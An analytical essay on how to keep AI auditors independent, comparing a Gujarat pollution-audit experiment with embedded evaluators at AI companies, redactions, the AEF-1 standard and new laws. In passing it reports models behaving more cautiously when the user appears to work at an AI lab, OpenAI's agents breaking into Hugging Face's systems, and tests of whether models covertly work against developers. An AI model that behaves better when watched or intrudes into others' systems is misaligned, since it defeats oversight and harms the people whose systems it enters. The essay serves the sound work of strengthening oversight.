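With seven audits, the probability is just above the regulator's threshold, so the regulator should refuse the model. A public record of every audit commissioned would solve this problem. If the regulator knew that the developer had stopped after its third audit and published only that report, it could count the two missing reports as "unsafe" and put the probability at 0.63.

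Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront, which makes it harder for a company to pay only for a rating it likes. But in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

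### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had needed an audit every year from private auditors, whom they hired and paid themselves. Most of the factories in the study were textile plants. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

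The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
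- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. The table uses the published regression results to compare the two systems. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

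| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors hid | 65% | 14% |
| Share of "within the limit" reports that were false | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, false readings were usually just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been keeping their pollution just within the law, the re-checks would have shown the same cluster. Some false reporting continued under the reform, where auditors reported 39% of plants in that range and the re-checks found 14%.

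Among firms that worked under both systems at the same time, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. A similar change in behaviour would greatly reduce the expected loss for the regulator of AI models. If an auditor with an accuracy of 0.8 hid 65% of its "unsafe" signals, the regulator's expected loss would be 0.70, the same as if it had consulted nobody. If the auditor hid 14%, the loss would be 0.40, not far above the 0.32 with an honest auditor.

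The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. The average reduction is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few plants with very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11.

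Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, re-checks or pay for accuracy each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With re-checks alone, auditors looking for clients would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the tests, and if the fee were generous but nobody re-checked the audits, auditors could still take bribes.

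The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The pay may have caused the jump, but at about the same time the auditors also learned exactly how the researchers measured their accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, which suggests that re-checks had an effect of their own.

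### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

AI companies still invite their own auditors and negotiate the terms. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who would work inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

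Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
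|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
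| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much control an auditee can keep. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak with staff OpenAI has approved. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

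The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. This right is valuable because readers can treat the refusal as a warning. But if an employee never comes forward because contact requires OpenAI's involvement, readers will get no warning.

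Critics argue that these terms break Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman publicly promised much more. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak with staff not on the approved list.

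Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise their new friends. The Gujarat auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant, while Apollo will spend months at OpenAI.

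Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce kept the task the same but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using an employee's account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

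### What redactions cost the reader

A study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November shows what an auditor can learn with deep access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, although it was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

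However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

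Both concerns may be real. But outside readers can hardly verify a conclusion published without its evidence, so they have only METR's reputation to rely on. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the full report for itself and letting the company redact the public version. Private reviewers already do something similar. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by an AI model and described the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

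A company's power to approve a whole report is more worrying than its power to redact evidence. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers could give that post less weight because METR told them about the arrangement. If OpenAI had blocked the post, readers might never have known about the evaluation.

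### The accord and the new laws

Public rules leave many of these terms to the companies. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to set up internal controls, have outsiders assess them and give a board committee oversight of the findings. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she may gain from stricter qualifications, but readers can check her criticism against the text of the accord.

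In the autumn of 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit. A registry can help a regulator find qualified auditors, but to prevent developers from shopping for favorable opinions, the regulator would also need a record of every audit they commission.

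Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty ensures that audits happen, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the same radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law.

Draft rules in the European Union would give officials much stronger rights of access. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft, under which evaluations could involve a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have. If a public body can demand this access, an auditor working for it has less need to please the company.

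### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, also publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, with a checklist of disclosures. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Under AEF-1, a company may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator of its system, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

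Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist's questions miss common conflicts. The employment question covers only staff who work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left a company or hope to join one. During METR's study of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment correctly read "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which went beyond what the question required. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

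The ban on financial control also applies only to the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the assessment. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

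Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in".

People involved in the forum had responded to Bak-Coleman's earlier criticism of their industry ties by pointing him to AEF-1. The evaluators' record is a stronger defence. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that an Anthropic report on risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR the access it needed for the November study. This shows that an evaluator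 can criticise a company and still work with it later, though one example can't rule out that evaluators sometimes soften their findings. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

### Choosing who appoints and who pays

Having the regulator appoint auditors addresses the bias that comes from wanting to be hired again. The best evidence for this comes from the Gujarat experiment, which tested it only in combination with other changes. Random assignment would be harder for AI audits. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor's income. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they could lose much of their work if they lost access to one leading developer.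 Drawing auditors at random from this small group would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but the developer could still try to win favour with all of them.

Outsiders can also examine public models without anyone appointing them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that some experts want legal protection for this work. Such protection would remove the developer's power to choose who does it, but would not give outsiders access to unreleased models or internal records.

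Paying auditors from a central fund addresses the financial side of the same bias. In the radio report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that companies and governments pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This would make auditors less dependent on any one developer, but if the industry controlled the fund, it might still favour lenient auditors. The fund would also need to pay enough for thorough tests, as the Gujarat fund did.

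Even an evaluator that accepts no fee, like METR, needs developers to give it access. Central payment would therefore do little if developers could still refuse to work with critical auditors. It needs to be combined with public rights of access, as in the European draft. The experiment in Gujarat did not test access rights separately, because the law already required plants there to submit to audits.

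Re-checks are easier to copy in part. The Gujarat colleges could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment, but AI has no equivalent single reading. A second team could still rerun a random fifth of the tests, or the regulator could test auditors on models with planted flaws. An auditor's pay could then depend on the results, in line with the theory of rewards for accuracy. The threat of a penalty also has to matter to the developer. About 10% of the Gujarat plants had lost their electricity or water connection at least once in the year before the study, but a company that breaks the White House accord faces no such penalty.

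### Several auditors and what they reveal

Using several auditors guards against one being lenient or missing a flaw, but only if they all examine the same question. Three honest and independent auditors would reduce the regulator's expected loss from 0.32 to 0.17, but four auditors with four different questions, as in OpenAI's pilot, would leave each answer as uncertain as a single report. In their letter, the researchers ask companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it possible to compare the groups' findings. The support for using several auditors comes mainly from theory and tests of AI judges. In Gujarat, the second measurement covered only a fifth of readings, which suggests that repeating only some audits could be a cheaper option.

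Auditors should usually submit their reports before they see one another's. This reduces the errors that come from following a shared opinion, which laboratory experiments on voting have found even among people with the same aims. The auditors can then discuss their findings and revise their reports, and the regulator can keep both versions. However, a panel may do better by conferring first if its evidence is weak and its threshold is close to the regulator's.

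Publishing dissent protects the regulator from a majority that is biased or has missed something. METR acknowledged that members of its team disagreed about Anthropic's rate of progress, which gave readers more information than a single agreed estimate would have. The evidence that publication improves decisions is indirect. Pooling several audit reports can recover findings that any one report misses. But naming each person who supported approval may make auditors too cautious, as may have happened on American drug committees. A regulator could publish the reasons for dissent and name the dissenting organisation, but not its individual staff.

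When auditors disclose their interests, readers can judge which way a report is likely to be biased. The newspaper readers in Knight and Chiang's study discounted predictable endorsements, so disclosure can work, but only if the auditor reveals the relevant ties and readers know how to account for them. A short standard summary, sometimes called an audit card, could list each auditor's funders, recent and prospective employers, access and redactions. Disclosure does not change the auditor's incentives, so it cannot replace independent appointment and payment.

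The card should also name the AI models that the auditor used. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on-site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, describes these agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). If such agents run on the audited company's own models, they may share the company's blind spots or favour the company, even when the people in charge are independent. Graded disclosure of shared components, like the scheme that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, would let a regulator recognise this risk before counting the report as an independent opinion.
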